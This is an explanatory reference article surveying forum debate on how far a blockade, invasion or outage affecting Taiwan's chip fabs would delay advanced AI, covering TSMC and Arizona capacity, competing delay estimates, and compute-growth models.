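# Would a Taiwan disruption delay advanced AI? The debate on LessWrong and the EA Forum

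## Why Taiwan matters to AI forecasts

Taiwan is the main source of the chips that train and run advanced AI models. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, working from other firms' designs. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. A Taiwan disruption, meaning any event that stops or sharply cuts the island's chip exports, would hit nearly every large AI developer at once.

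Since 2022, writers on the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum have argued over how long a disruption in Taiwan would delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. LessWrong grew up around the study of rationality and the risks of AI. The EA Forum belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Answers range from almost no delay to more than a decade, partly because writers picture different events and partly because they disagree about what drives AI progress.

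### How an AI chip gets made

The first stage in producing compute, the processing power available for training and running AI models, is chip design. Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but own no fabs, the factories that make chips. They send their designs to a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC. Most of the designers work in the United States, so a Taiwan disruption would leave chip design largely unaffected.

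The next stage, fabrication, depends most on Taiwan. In a 2023 report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on how Taiwan might protect its chip industry, Yadav and Reason describe hundreds of precise steps that build circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML transfer the circuit patterns to each wafer through photomasks, plates that carry the design. Labels such as "5 nm" and "3 nm" name generations of the process and do not measure any part of the chip. Yadav and Reason report that the 3 nm process fits about 315 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 185 million at 5 nm. The denser chips can do more computation in the same area and usually use less energy for each operation. Developers could train models on chips from older processes, but Yadav and Reason estimate that this would cost up to 10 or 20 times as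 much.

Running a fab takes experience as well as machines. A new production line makes many faulty chips until its engineers have learned its quirks, and much of what they learn is never written down.

The wafer is cut into dies, bare pieces of silicon that still need packaging. Packaging an AI chip is demanding because several dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory have to sit close together on one base so that data can pass between them quickly. The memory comes mostly from South Korea, but TSMC does much of the packaging itself in Taiwan and is adding capacity there. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the town of Taibao is becoming one of the largest packaging sites in the world.

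Last, contract manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers. Many of these firms are Taiwanese, but they also have plants in North America, and a server assembly line is far easier to move than a fab.

### TSMC's share, and Arizona's

Common figures for TSMC's dominance measure different things. News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research for the broadest figure, TSMC's 75% share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes older and simpler chips but excludes companies that manufacture their own products, such as the memory maker Micron. The better figure for AI is the US Department of Commerce's April 2024 estimate that TSMC made more than 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which process information rather than store it. Both figures count TSMC's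 output worldwide, not just in Taiwan, and some of its fabs are now in Phoenix, Arizona.

TSMC's Phoenix plants could replace only a small part of the advanced chips it makes in Taiwan. Handel Jones, who runs the research firm International Business Strategies, gave the New York Times estimates in December 2026, which the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 relayed in *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026). Arizona can make about 30,000 wafers a month on a 4 nm process. In Taiwan, TSMC makes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month, and its best processes are about two generations ahead. Jones put Arizona at 10% to 12% of TSMC's global supply, but his wafer counts suggest that he meant advanced chips only and was comparing Arizona's output with Taiwan's. Arizona's share of the two combined is 9% to 11%. Its share of everything TSMC makes, some 15 million wafers in 2025, is closer to 2%.

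Even that overstates what AI developers could count on, because other customers want the same wafers. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that Apple alone expects more than 100 million chips from the site this year. Chips made in Arizona also still go back to Taiwan for packaging, so a disruption there would leave many of them unfinished. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reports that TSMC began early work on a packaging plant in Phoenix in 2026 and aims to have advanced packaging running there before 2029. In the meantime, TSMC is working with outside firms to fill the packaging gap.

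The situation will improve slowly as TSMC expands in Arizona. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives dates for moving equipment into the next two fabs, and GeekRadar gives the production targets.

| Phoenix fab | Process | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 nm class (N4) | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm (N3) | Building complete; equipment due from the fourth quarter of 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
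| Third | 2 nm (N2) and its successor A16 | Equipment due from September 2027, volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | – | Early work on the site |
| Fifth | – | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026; no production date |

The full plan is for 12 fabs and packaging plants at $265 billion, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Once TSMC has finished the fabs it has announced, about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and better should be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Most of it would still be in Taiwan, whose rules also require TSMC to keep its foreign fabs at least one generation behind its Taiwanese ones.

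Other manufacturers cannot easily fill the gap. In early 2026 *TSMC Risk*, an article in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argued that TSMC was already the constraint on the AI build-out. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had told investors that the big cloud companies were short of chips, not electricity. Wei also said that a new fab takes two to three years to build, so the $52 billion to $56 billion TSMC planned to invest in 2026 would add almost no capacity before 2028. Samsung and Intel can make advanced chips, but a customer needs years to get a design working on an unfamiliar process, and few had tried.

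### Blockade, invasion, outage

Forum writers often discuss "losing Taiwan" without saying how it would be lost. In an interview that a newsletter crossposted to the EA Forum in 2022, for example, one of the speakers asked listeners to imagine the island suddenly without electricity, then reasoned about a world that had also lost Taiwan's engineers and had to relearn their trade. A power cut would not cause that loss of expertise. An analysis of AI supply needs to treat three cases separately.

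In a blockade, China stops traffic to and from the island but the fabs stay intact. The supply of new chips from Taiwan falls to almost nothing once the last shipments have arrived. The fabs would probably slow down or stop too, since they need imported chemicals and spare parts, and the power grid needs imported fuel. But because the machines and staff would still be there, exports could resume within weeks or months of the blockade ending, starting with whatever the fabs had finished in the meantime. How long the interruption lasts, and on what terms it ends, would then depend mostly on politics. Beijing might ask for better access to TSMC's chips as part of a settlement.

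An invasion could destroy Taiwan's fabs or leave them standing but unusable. Yadav and Reason considered how Taiwan might keep them out of Chinese hands. They thought a threat to blow up the fabs would deter nobody and a mass evacuation of key staff was unlikely. They found quiet sabotage of critical equipment more credible. Taiwan's intelligence chief at the time, Chen Ming-tong, had hinted at something similar when he said that if China captured the golden hen, "it won't be able to lay golden eggs". Yadav and Reason assumed that the buildings would survive the fighting. Some later forum posts drop that assumption, or argue that it hardly matters because ASML would stop servicing its machines, engineers would flee, and production would end on the first day of the war whatever Taiwan's government decided.

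Stratechery points out that Chinese missiles could destroy the fabs without an invasion. If nobody could restart them, restoring supply would mean building new fabs elsewhere. In peacetime and with its own engineers, TSMC chose its Arizona site in 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Its second Arizona fab will have taken about two years to go from a finished building to volume production. After a war, many of those engineers might be dead, captive or scattered.

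A temporary outage at TSMC, from an earthquake, a long power failure or a cyberattack, is the mildest of the three scenarios. The company loses the wafers in production and deliveries drop for weeks or months, but capacity comes back and customers catch up. Only damage to machines that are slow to replace would bring the delay closer to that of an invasion. Readers can therefore infer very little about an outage or a short blockade from an estimate of a ten-year setback, or about a war from a quick recovery after either one.

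### Installed compute, new supply and timelines

A disruption would cut new supply, the AI chips delivered in a given period, and so slow the growth of installed compute, the AI chips already in data centers. The installed chips would keep running.

A made-up example shows how they interact. Suppose developers hold 100 units of compute and expect the stock to double every year, to 200 and then 400. If deliveries stop completely for two years, they end up with 100 units, minus breakdowns, instead of the planned 400. If deliveries then return at a pace that doubles the stock every year, each later compute milestone arrives two years late, so the delay equals the interruption. But going from 100 to 200 in a year takes 100 new units, and the fabs delivered only 50 in the year before the stop. If they resume at that rate, the stock reaches 150 after a year and the delay keeps growing. A partial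 cut matters less than a full one, though perhaps not by much. With a tenth of planned deliveries still arriving, about Arizona's share today, the stock would be 110 after the first year of the disruption instead of 200.

Whether a delay in compute is also a delay in AGI depends on how one forecasts AGI. AI timelines, forecasts of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, often lean on compute because larger training runs have for years produced more capable models in a fairly regular way, and because forecasters can count chips. A common method is to guess how much compute AGI would take with today's techniques, project how fast compute will grow, and see when the two meet. The forecaster then has to allow for algorithmic progress, the improvements in methods that give better AI from the same compute. Multiplying the two gives what forecasters call effective compute:

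effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If the number of chips and the efficiency of algorithms both double each year, effective compute grows fourfold. If the supply of new chips stopped completely, effective compute would still double each year, so progress would continue at half the pace. Forecasters who attribute most progress to algorithms will expect a smaller slowdown.

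Algorithmic progress also depends on compute. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips, and so do the AI systems that now do a growing part of the research. If experiments are the bottleneck, a freeze in compute also slows algorithmic progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, gives compute figures for two fictional leading companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Several forum posts about Taiwan start from those figures.

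### Who has written about it

Little has been written on the question. The earliest piece is the 2022 newsletter crosspost, a conversation with two semiconductor policy specialists who were thinking more about the world economy than about AI. Its author said he was new to the literature on AI timelines and invited someone to help him adapt the analysis. A commenter asked almost immediately whether so much compute already existed that shutting the fabs would make little difference. In 2023, a contest essay took up the subject, and Yadav and Reason published their report, which is mainly about who would end up controlling the fabs. They chose not to model how an invasion would unfold.

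Most of the rest dates from 2025 or later. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's success with lower-grade chips led some people to reconsider how much Taiwan's fabs matter. *AI 2027* then gave people a detailed timeline to amend. Once some of its forecasters had put their median dates for superhuman AI in the 2030s, there was more time for a war unrelated to AI to start first. These later contributions are mostly short posts and comment threads. One of the more detailed ones is by a LessWrong writer who claims no expertise on China and no forecasting experience, calls the section on compute mostly speculation, and asks people who know more to build a proper model.

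## The case for a delay of years

Estimates of the setback run from 20 months to 15 years, and much of the spread comes from writers measuring different things. Some estimate how long the world would make fewer chips, and others estimate how long a replacement fab or a rival's technology would take. Only a few estimate how much later AGI would arrive. Nearly all the writers assume an invasion that leaves Taiwan's fabs destroyed or unusable.

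The longest estimate of the delay comes from ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* (2022), a newsletter conversation shared on the EA Forum that year. A LessWrong scenario, *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (2025), gives a middle estimate, and another LessWrong post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, cites the shortest. The other estimates come from forum comments, including one by a writer of the 2023 contest essay.

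| Estimate | Where it appears | What it measures | Support given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perhaps 15 years | ChinaTalk | Reduced output of all chips | Conversation with two specialists; no calculation |
| 10 years or more | LessWrong comment | Setback to chipmaking | A sentence or two |
| "A handful of years" | EA Forum reply by a writer of the contest essay | Delay to transformative AGI | A list of steps, with no times attached |
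| Over four years | *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | Time to build replacement fabs | Stated as part of a story |
| "A couple of years" | EA Forum comment, 2025 | Delay to AI timelines | One sentence |
| 20 months | *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | Time for other firms to catch up with TSMC | Cited from a report |

### Fifteen years of fewer chips

Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, predicted that if war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, world output would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Replacing the industry would take trillions of dollars. Even with the money, new fabs and tools would take years to build, and he thought the engineers' know-how might take decades to recover. He did not explain how he arrived at the 15-year estimate.

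Most of the reasoning came from his guests. Eric Breckenfeld, then director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, said that building new fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea would take at least a few years, and that even this estimate was optimistic. The fabs' owners would then have to achieve a good yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. TSMC gets high yields from processes its competitors can't master, and closely guards its methods. Breckenfeld said that if its engineers were gone too, the rest of the world would be at least a decade behind.

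The other guest, Hassan Khan, recalled what TSMC's leaders had said about the company's expansion. In Taiwan it can send its best people straight to a fab that has a problem. Getting them to Arizona takes two days, they arrive jet-lagged, and video calls are a poor substitute. ASML and other toolmakers also keep teams beside TSMC's fabs, and many suppliers have factories nearby, around the city of Hsinchu. When a commenter on the EA Forum asked about other chipmakers, Schneider answered that Samsung and Intel could not produce chips without Taiwanese inputs, which would take years to replace.

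If Schneider is right about the inputs, Samsung and Intel would soon be in trouble too and might not be able to fill the gap. But he did not say which inputs he meant or how much of them other chipmakers have in stock. The estimates of a decade and 15 years also depend on losing the engineers. An embargo would not remove them, so the 15-year figure fits a war much better than the embargo Schneider also had in mind. Even in a war, Khan expected some specialists, especially suppliers' foreign staff, to escape and take their knowledge to fabs elsewhere.

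The estimate covers every kind of chip, so its implications for AI are harder to judge. Schneider compared the disruption with the recent chip shortage, when a shortfall of about 20% hurt 169 industries by Goldman Sachs's count. AI developers can pay far more for a wafer than carmakers can, so they would probably be among the first to get whatever supply remained. But Taiwan makes a much larger share of advanced chips than of chips in general, so AI would lose more of its supply at the start. Breckenfeld came closest to addressing AI when he said that Google and Amazon would stop building servers and that cloud computing would more or less stop growing, but he did not say for how long.

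In a LessWrong thread about what might cause an AI bust, one commenter gave a similar figure, writing that losing TSMC could easily set chipmaking back 10 years or more because the supply chain is so complex. Another participant called that misinformed because TSMC has fabs abroad and the US government could use the Defense Production Act to direct industry in an emergency. The first commenter replied that the most advanced fabs are in Taiwan and that a war would disrupt shipping from South Korea and Japan too. That reply has some merit, since South Korea has Samsung's main fabs and makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Neither commenter worked out how long rebuilding would take.

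Some evidence has emerged since 2022 on whether TSMC can transfer its skills abroad. Morris Chang, the company's founder, had called the American push to make more chips at home "a very expensive exercise in futility", but SemiAnalysis' *tsmc overseas fabs a success* reports that the overseas fabs now run in high volume. This counts against the most pessimistic view, but it does not test Breckenfeld's worst case. He had expected the Arizona fabs to work because Taiwanese engineers would come over to run them and ASML would send people to help. After an invasion, no more engineers would come from Taiwan, but Phoenix would already have people who know how to run a TSMC process, which it did not when he spoke.

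### "A handful of years" to AGI

The 2023 contest essay estimated the chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Transformative AGI is a higher bar than what most forum writers mean by AGI, because it has to be cheap enough to replace human workers widely and needs robot bodies for physical jobs. In the essay's account of a typical invasion, the supply of TSMC chips to AGI developers falls drastically for many years, which delays transformative AGI by years.

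This could happen without anyone bombing the fabs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had said that an invader would find them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of chemicals, spare parts and software. The essay also covers cases in which little or nothing shuts down. China might keep the fabs running and sell their output at home, or the risk of war alone might deter investors from building more fabs in Taiwan.

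The essay doesn't say how many years the delay would last, but it gives a 75% chance that a severe war, if one broke out, would push transformative AGI past 2042. It uses that figure to reach a 70% chance that war does not derail AGI. The 75% depends heavily on the deadline. According to the essay, if transformative AGI came by 2043 at all, it would probably come in the last five years or so, when even a short delay could make it miss. The essay advises anyone who expects transformative AGI within five or 10 years to cut their estimates of derailment substantially.

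A commenter on the essay's EA Forum post thought it overstated TSMC's importance. The commenter said that Samsung was only about one generation behind and Intel about two, and that a year earlier Nvidia had been using Samsung for its cutting-edge GPUs, the type of chip it sells for AI. Samsung had also announced a 3 nm process before TSMC did, though the commenter conceded that its yields were reportedly poor and that such labels mean little. The point about Nvidia is weaker than it sounds, because Samsung made gaming chips for Nvidia in that period, while TSMC made the V100, A100 and H100, the data-center chips that AI developers were buying.

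One of the essay's writers answered that AGI was entirely feasible without TSMC, but that losing the company would probably delay it by "a handful of years". He listed what would have to happen first:

1. Nvidia bids for production capacity at Samsung.
2. Samsung works out how far it can get out of its contracts with existing customers.
3. Engineers from both companies rework the GPU designs to fit Samsung's design rules, which set how small and how close together the parts of a circuit can be.
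4. Samsung makes new photomasks and starts production.
5. The engineers deal with early manufacturing faults and raise the yield.
6. Chipmakers build new fabs, enough to serve TSMC's other stranded customers, such as Apple, and to get Nvidia back to its old volumes.

Investors would be nervous throughout the conflict because they would not know whether it was about to spread or end, and either would change what a new fab was worth.

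He did not say how long each step would take, and some of them could overlap. Nvidia could start the redesign while Samsung was still reviewing contracts, and construction of new fabs could begin in the first month. In a 2025 EA Forum discussion of chip policy, one participant estimated that designing an AI chip takes one and a half to two years. Adapting a finished design should take no longer. The first five steps might therefore produce some Samsung-made GPUs within two or three years, if Samsung had production lines available. Most of the handful of years must come from the sixth step.

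Whether Samsung would have the lines depends on when the war comes, and he gave two examples. In 2023, Nvidia could not expect to outbid Apple, which was making about $10 billion in profit a month and would lose it without chips. In an imagined 2035, Nvidia is worth $10 trillion and can outbid anyone, but it gains little by moving to Samsung because it already uses much of the capacity at both Samsung and TSMC.

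The present partly resembles both examples. AI developers are much richer than they were in 2023, and they already want more chips than they can get. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026), TSMC has nine sites and dozens of large fabs, on which it has spent nearly $240 billion in ten years. Many of those fabs can process orders of magnitude more wafers than Intel using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which is needed for the most advanced chips. The commenter was right that Samsung and Intel are not far behind in technology, and AI developers could tolerate the lower efficiency of chips one generation behind. The larger problem is that the two companies could supply so few wafers.

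### Four years to rebuild

*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* (April 2025) answers *AI 2027*, keeping most of that scenario's technical assumptions but changing the politics. By early 2026, a trade war has cut the United States off from most Taiwanese chips. China invades Taiwan at the end of the year, and TSMC's engineers wreck their own plant to keep it out of Chinese hands. The United States and China then race to build the world's largest chip foundry, but even the most optimistic projections put completion more than four years away. A global depression has already disrupted earlier plans for new fabs in both countries.

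After the invasion, OpenBrain still has the world's largest computing cluster, but it can only train models up to about ten times larger than its existing ones. The president also limits how many chips the company may keep for itself. DeepCent pools China's computing resources and spends more than 90 days training a model that speeds up its research threefold. Researchers keep finding more efficient methods, but the gains begin to level off, and by December 2027 progress has become very slow.

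In this story, building takes four years, but the length of the delay to AI is left open. Most people in it believe that AGI arrived in late 2026. Superhuman AI does not arrive by the end of the decade, and the story stops in 2027 without giving a date for it. In the comments, a member of the *AI 2027* team called the scenario the best alternative anyone had sent in so far, but asked what happened in 2028 and 2029 and when AGI would come. Another commenter had sketched a similar war in which both sides reach advanced but badly aligned models by 2030 or earlier, which would be a delay of at most three years from the original *AI 2027* scenario.

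The building time is realistic. In the 2025 discussion of chip policy, two participants argued over whether such policy comes too late to matter. One said that a fab takes two to three years to build in Taiwan and took about four in Arizona. The other counted five years for Arizona, from the announcement in May 2020 to the first chips. Both were close, since TSMC reached volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. A country that lost its chip supply in a war would also start from a decision to build, so the higher figures are the better guide for a new site.

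Fabs that are already under construction would open sooner. A commenter on *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argued that the 2022 forecast had become too pessimistic, because the Arizona fab was running and seemed to be ahead of schedule, and the United States had begun to deal with its dependence on imported rare earths. The dates partly support this. In the 2025 discussion, the second Arizona fab was due to open in 2028, but TSMC now expects volume production there in the second half of 2027. Chip designers also persuaded TSMC to spread its production more widely, according to Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs*, after the heads of Nvidia, Apple and AMD were "shocked" in 2023 to hear how soon an invasion might disrupt their supply.

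Factories in Arizona still make only a small fraction as many advanced chips as Taiwan does. Everyone trying to replace the rest would compete for EUV lithography machines, which only ASML makes. AI developers would not need all of Taiwan's output replaced, because many of its advanced wafers become phone chips, but they would have to bid against other buyers for the chips available.

The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* reaches much the same conclusion. New capacity elsewhere could reduce the damage in the short or medium term, but replacing Taiwan's chips would be "nearly impossible" even over several years. Taiwan's own capacity is also growing. Tom's Hardware calls TSMC's current expansion the most aggressive in its history, and much of it is in Taiwan. Production in Arizona can therefore grow quickly without reducing the world's dependence on the island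 by nearly as much.

Four years is therefore a fair estimate for the first large fab on a new site, but probably too short for a full replacement. Fifteen years looks too long for advanced chips unless the engineers are lost as well.

### Two years or less

The "couple of years" figure comes from the comments on a 2025 EA Forum post about how an invasion of Taiwan would affect the risk of global catastrophe. Several readers were surprised that the post left out the chip supply, which they thought might matter more than anything the post covered. One offered what he called a naive version of the argument, that an invasion would destroy the fabs and delay advanced AI by a couple of years. He suspected China would have a larger share of advanced chips once the industry recovered, but he thought this was very unclear and asked for someone to work the question out in more detail.

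The commenter's estimate of a two-year delay is shorter than the time it would take to rebuild the fabs. It could still be right, because Samsung, Intel and the Arizona fabs would supply some chips, and better algorithms would make up for part of the loss. But the commenter didn't make that argument, so the estimate is best read as a first guess.

The 20-month figure seems more solid because *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* takes it from a report. The post describes it only as the time other firms would need to catch up with TSMC, and presents it and the 15 years from ChinaTalk as competing estimates of the same thing, which they are not. The 15 years is about how many chips the world could make. Catching up could mean making chips as advanced as TSMC's or making as many of them, and the post does not specify which.

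Twenty months is too short for matching TSMC's output, because a single new fab takes two to three years even in Taiwan. It is more believable as an estimate of the technology gap, though on the low side. TSMC began making 3 nm chips in 2022 and 2 nm chips in 2025, so one generation takes it about three years. In 2023, Yadav and Reason put American chipmaking one or two generations behind Taiwan's, and possibly more, which would be at least three to six years.

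Neither reading measures how long AGI would be delayed. Samsung could match TSMC's best process in 20 months but have only a fraction of its production lines, which would leave developers short of chips. Changes in chip supply also take time to affect AI models, because developers have to install the chips and then train on them. In the 2025 discussion of chip policy, one participant estimated that tighter limits on China's chip purchases that year would start to affect Chinese models in 2027. If the lag after a Taiwan disruption were similar, the shortage would have little effect on developers in the first year or two, and a project already close to AGI might finish before it was affected.

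## The case that the delay would be short

In 2022, an EA Forum commenter asked whether existing chips would make lost fabs irrelevant. The commenter reasoned that if computing power doubled every 18 months, the output of the latest 18 months would match everything made before it, but found this too extreme to believe. Jordan Schneider replied about the supply chain around Hsinchu and the difficulty of switching a fab to another kind of chip, but didn't answer the question about existing chips.

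The stock of AI chips has since grown faster than the rate the commenter found hard to believe. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. Because most growth comes from new chips, losing them would hurt, but the remaining chips would still be several times what developers had when they trained their previous generation of models.

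The delay could be short because the chips already installed would keep running, and a merger could give one project more of them. Researchers would also keep improving algorithms. AGI might even be so close that the missing chips would have arrived too late to affect it.

### Installed chips and pooling

Installed compute would keep growing for a while after the last shipment. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those were running. If deliveries had stopped then, running compute would still have grown by a quarter as data centers switched on the rest.

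Developers could also get more training out of the chips they already had. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, partly because developers train for longer. After a disruption, they could lengthen their runs further or switch chips from serving paying customers to training. But longer runs finish later, and most developers need those customers.

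Pooling several companies' installed compute in one project would do more. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had a million or more and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000, so merging the three would roughly double what OpenAI had. Adding the AI labs inside Google and Meta would bring the total to three to four times OpenAI's compute. These estimates are rough, especially for Google and Meta, which use many of their chips for other things.

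A merged project could not use all of this compute immediately. OpenAI has mostly used Nvidia chips, while Anthropic also rents chips designed by Google and Amazon, and software written for one kind of chip must be adapted to run well on another. Pooling would also increase the project's compute only once. A commenter on *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* expected the US government to merge the AI companies after an invasion and then discover that it had no more compute to gather.

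### A worked example

An example made up for this reference shows how much these effects could matter. Suppose a developer's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, the rate *AI 2027* expects for OpenBrain. About 71% of its installed compute is then less than a year old. Suppose also that better algorithms contribute equally, so that effective compute grows 3.4 × 3.4, or about 11.6-fold, a year. The time needed to reach a goal is:

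years = log(required increase in effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

If the supply of new chips stopped completely and permanently while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow only 3.4-fold a year. If the developer pooled its chips with its rivals' and so had 2.5 times as many, the increase in effective compute it still needed would shrink by a factor of 2.5.

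| | Goal needing 10 times today's effective compute | Goal needing 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No disruption | 0.9 years | 2.8 years |
| No new chips | 1.9 years | 5.6 years |
| No new chips, 2.5-fold pooling | 1.1 years | 4.9 years |

Without pooling, every goal takes twice as long to reach because growth is half as fast. Pooling saves about nine months whatever the goal. That removes nearly all of the delay to the closer goal, which arrives only about two months late, but the more distant goal is still two years late.

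The growth rates are close to recent data. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, although a November 2026 entry in its *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold for the latest year. OpenAI's capacity grew faster, about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. With 2.6 for compute and 3.5 for algorithms, the delays without pooling are 0.8 years for the closer goal and 2.4 years for the more distant one, slightly less than in the table.

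### Algorithms need chips too

The example generously assumes that algorithms would keep improving at full speed on a fixed stock of chips. That may not hold, because some algorithms show their full benefit only when models are trained with a lot of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models using the transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that switching from the LSTM to an early form of the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

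Part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from running a known algorithm on more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that gains that depend on scale account for 88%, in logarithmic terms, of the improvement they could explain. Those gains would stop growing if compute stopped growing, and the researchers list semiconductor supply chains among the limits that could slow algorithmic progress substantially. However, they tested models far smaller than commercial ones and left out advances since 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

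Researchers also need chips for their experiments, and Whitfill and colleagues model this with an equation that economists use for research in general:

yearly improvement in algorithms ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. A higher β means good ideas become harder to find more quickly, and a higher λ means extra experiments help more. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually does too, but if E stops growing, each further doubling of A takes longer than the last.

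With this equation, the goals in the worked example take much longer to reach. The simplest choice that keeps algorithms improving 3.4-fold a year before the disruption is to set β and λ both to 1. The tenfold goal then takes 7.4 years after new supply stops, instead of 1.9. With both set to one half, it takes 3.5 years. The thousandfold goal takes at least half a century, so in practice reaching it would require new fabs.

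Pooling helps more in this version, because the merged project has 2.5 times as many chips for experiments as well as for training. The project reaches the tenfold goal in about a year under either setting, almost as soon as it would with no disruption. This assumes that it can use the extra chips immediately and that its researchers have enough good experiments to run on them.

Whitfill and colleagues used the equation to study a slowdown in compute growth, not a halt. They started from OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, and forecast the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. With the slowdown, agents that succeed half the time on month-long tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The forecast assumes that AI researchers could not make up for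 the missing chips, which Whitfill and colleagues call a contestable assumption.

Research on whether AI labor can replace chips is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses two models to estimate how well researchers' work can substitute for research compute. In the first, it substitutes well, so with plenty of AI researchers, progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips. The second accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and it implies that extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. The data did not settle which model is right.

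A more recent estimate suggests that AI can't yet sustain its own progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute, which is close to the situation after a disruption. They calculate that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the increase has been roughly 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, but add that this figure has been rising and might pass 15% soon. If it did before a war, losing the fabs would matter much less.

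### Too late to matter

The 2025 EA Forum discussion of chip policy started with a post arguing that such policy may come too late. According to the post, if AI takes off soon, the location of the chips is already decided, because policies on fabs and power plants produce results over the next decade rather than before 2028.

The post was about policy, so the comparison with a war is imperfect, because a government needs years to add a fab but could lose one in a day. The lag between chip deliveries and new models applies in both cases, and it could let a project already close to AGI finish before a chip shortage slowed it.

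The participant who expected limits on chip sales to affect Chinese models after about two years thought that limits on chipmaking equipment would take about five. The post's writer then added a note accepting that export controls would probably matter, but still not policies on chip production. A Taiwan disruption is more like an export control, because it cuts off finished chips. So on the writer's revised view, a disruption could delay AGI if AGI was more than about two years away.

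### A simulation of the race

The mid-2025 LessWrong post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* estimates the effects of an invasion. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The post takes its starting figures from *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain's chips perform 6.4 × 10^26 operations a month in May 2025 and DeepCent's perform 7.2 × 10^25. OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's grows fivefold.

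The invasion destroys Taiwan's fabs in either March or November 2026. The United States then has to rely on domestic chips, which cuts OpenBrain's supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18. The government may respond by giving OpenBrain its rivals' chips, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. A merger in May 2026 also multiplies DeepCent's compute by 2.5.

The post then adds up each company's monthly progress in two ways. In the "pro-compute" version, progress is proportional to compute. In the "anti-compute" version, it is proportional to the square root of compute, so a company needs four times as many chips to progress twice as fast. The square root is based on an estimate in *AI 2027* that compute and algorithms have each produced about half of past progress.

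In the pro-compute version, if the invasion happens in November 2026 and OpenBrain then gets its rivals' chips, DeepCent catches up after 41 months, when each company has performed 3 × 10^29 operations in total. The post gives the date as December 2028, but 41 months after May 2025 is October 2028. If OpenBrain doesn't get the chips, DeepCent catches up after 33 months, in February 2028. If the invasion happens in March 2026 and OpenBrain does get them, DeepCent catches up after 37 months, in June 2028.

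These dates mark when the two companies' totals become equal, not when AGI arrives. The post is about whether the United States would have enough of a lead to slow down and fix a dangerous model. The anti-compute results are also about this lead. If China steals Agent-2, one of OpenBrain's models, the American lead shrinks to three months with a March invasion or eight months with a November one.

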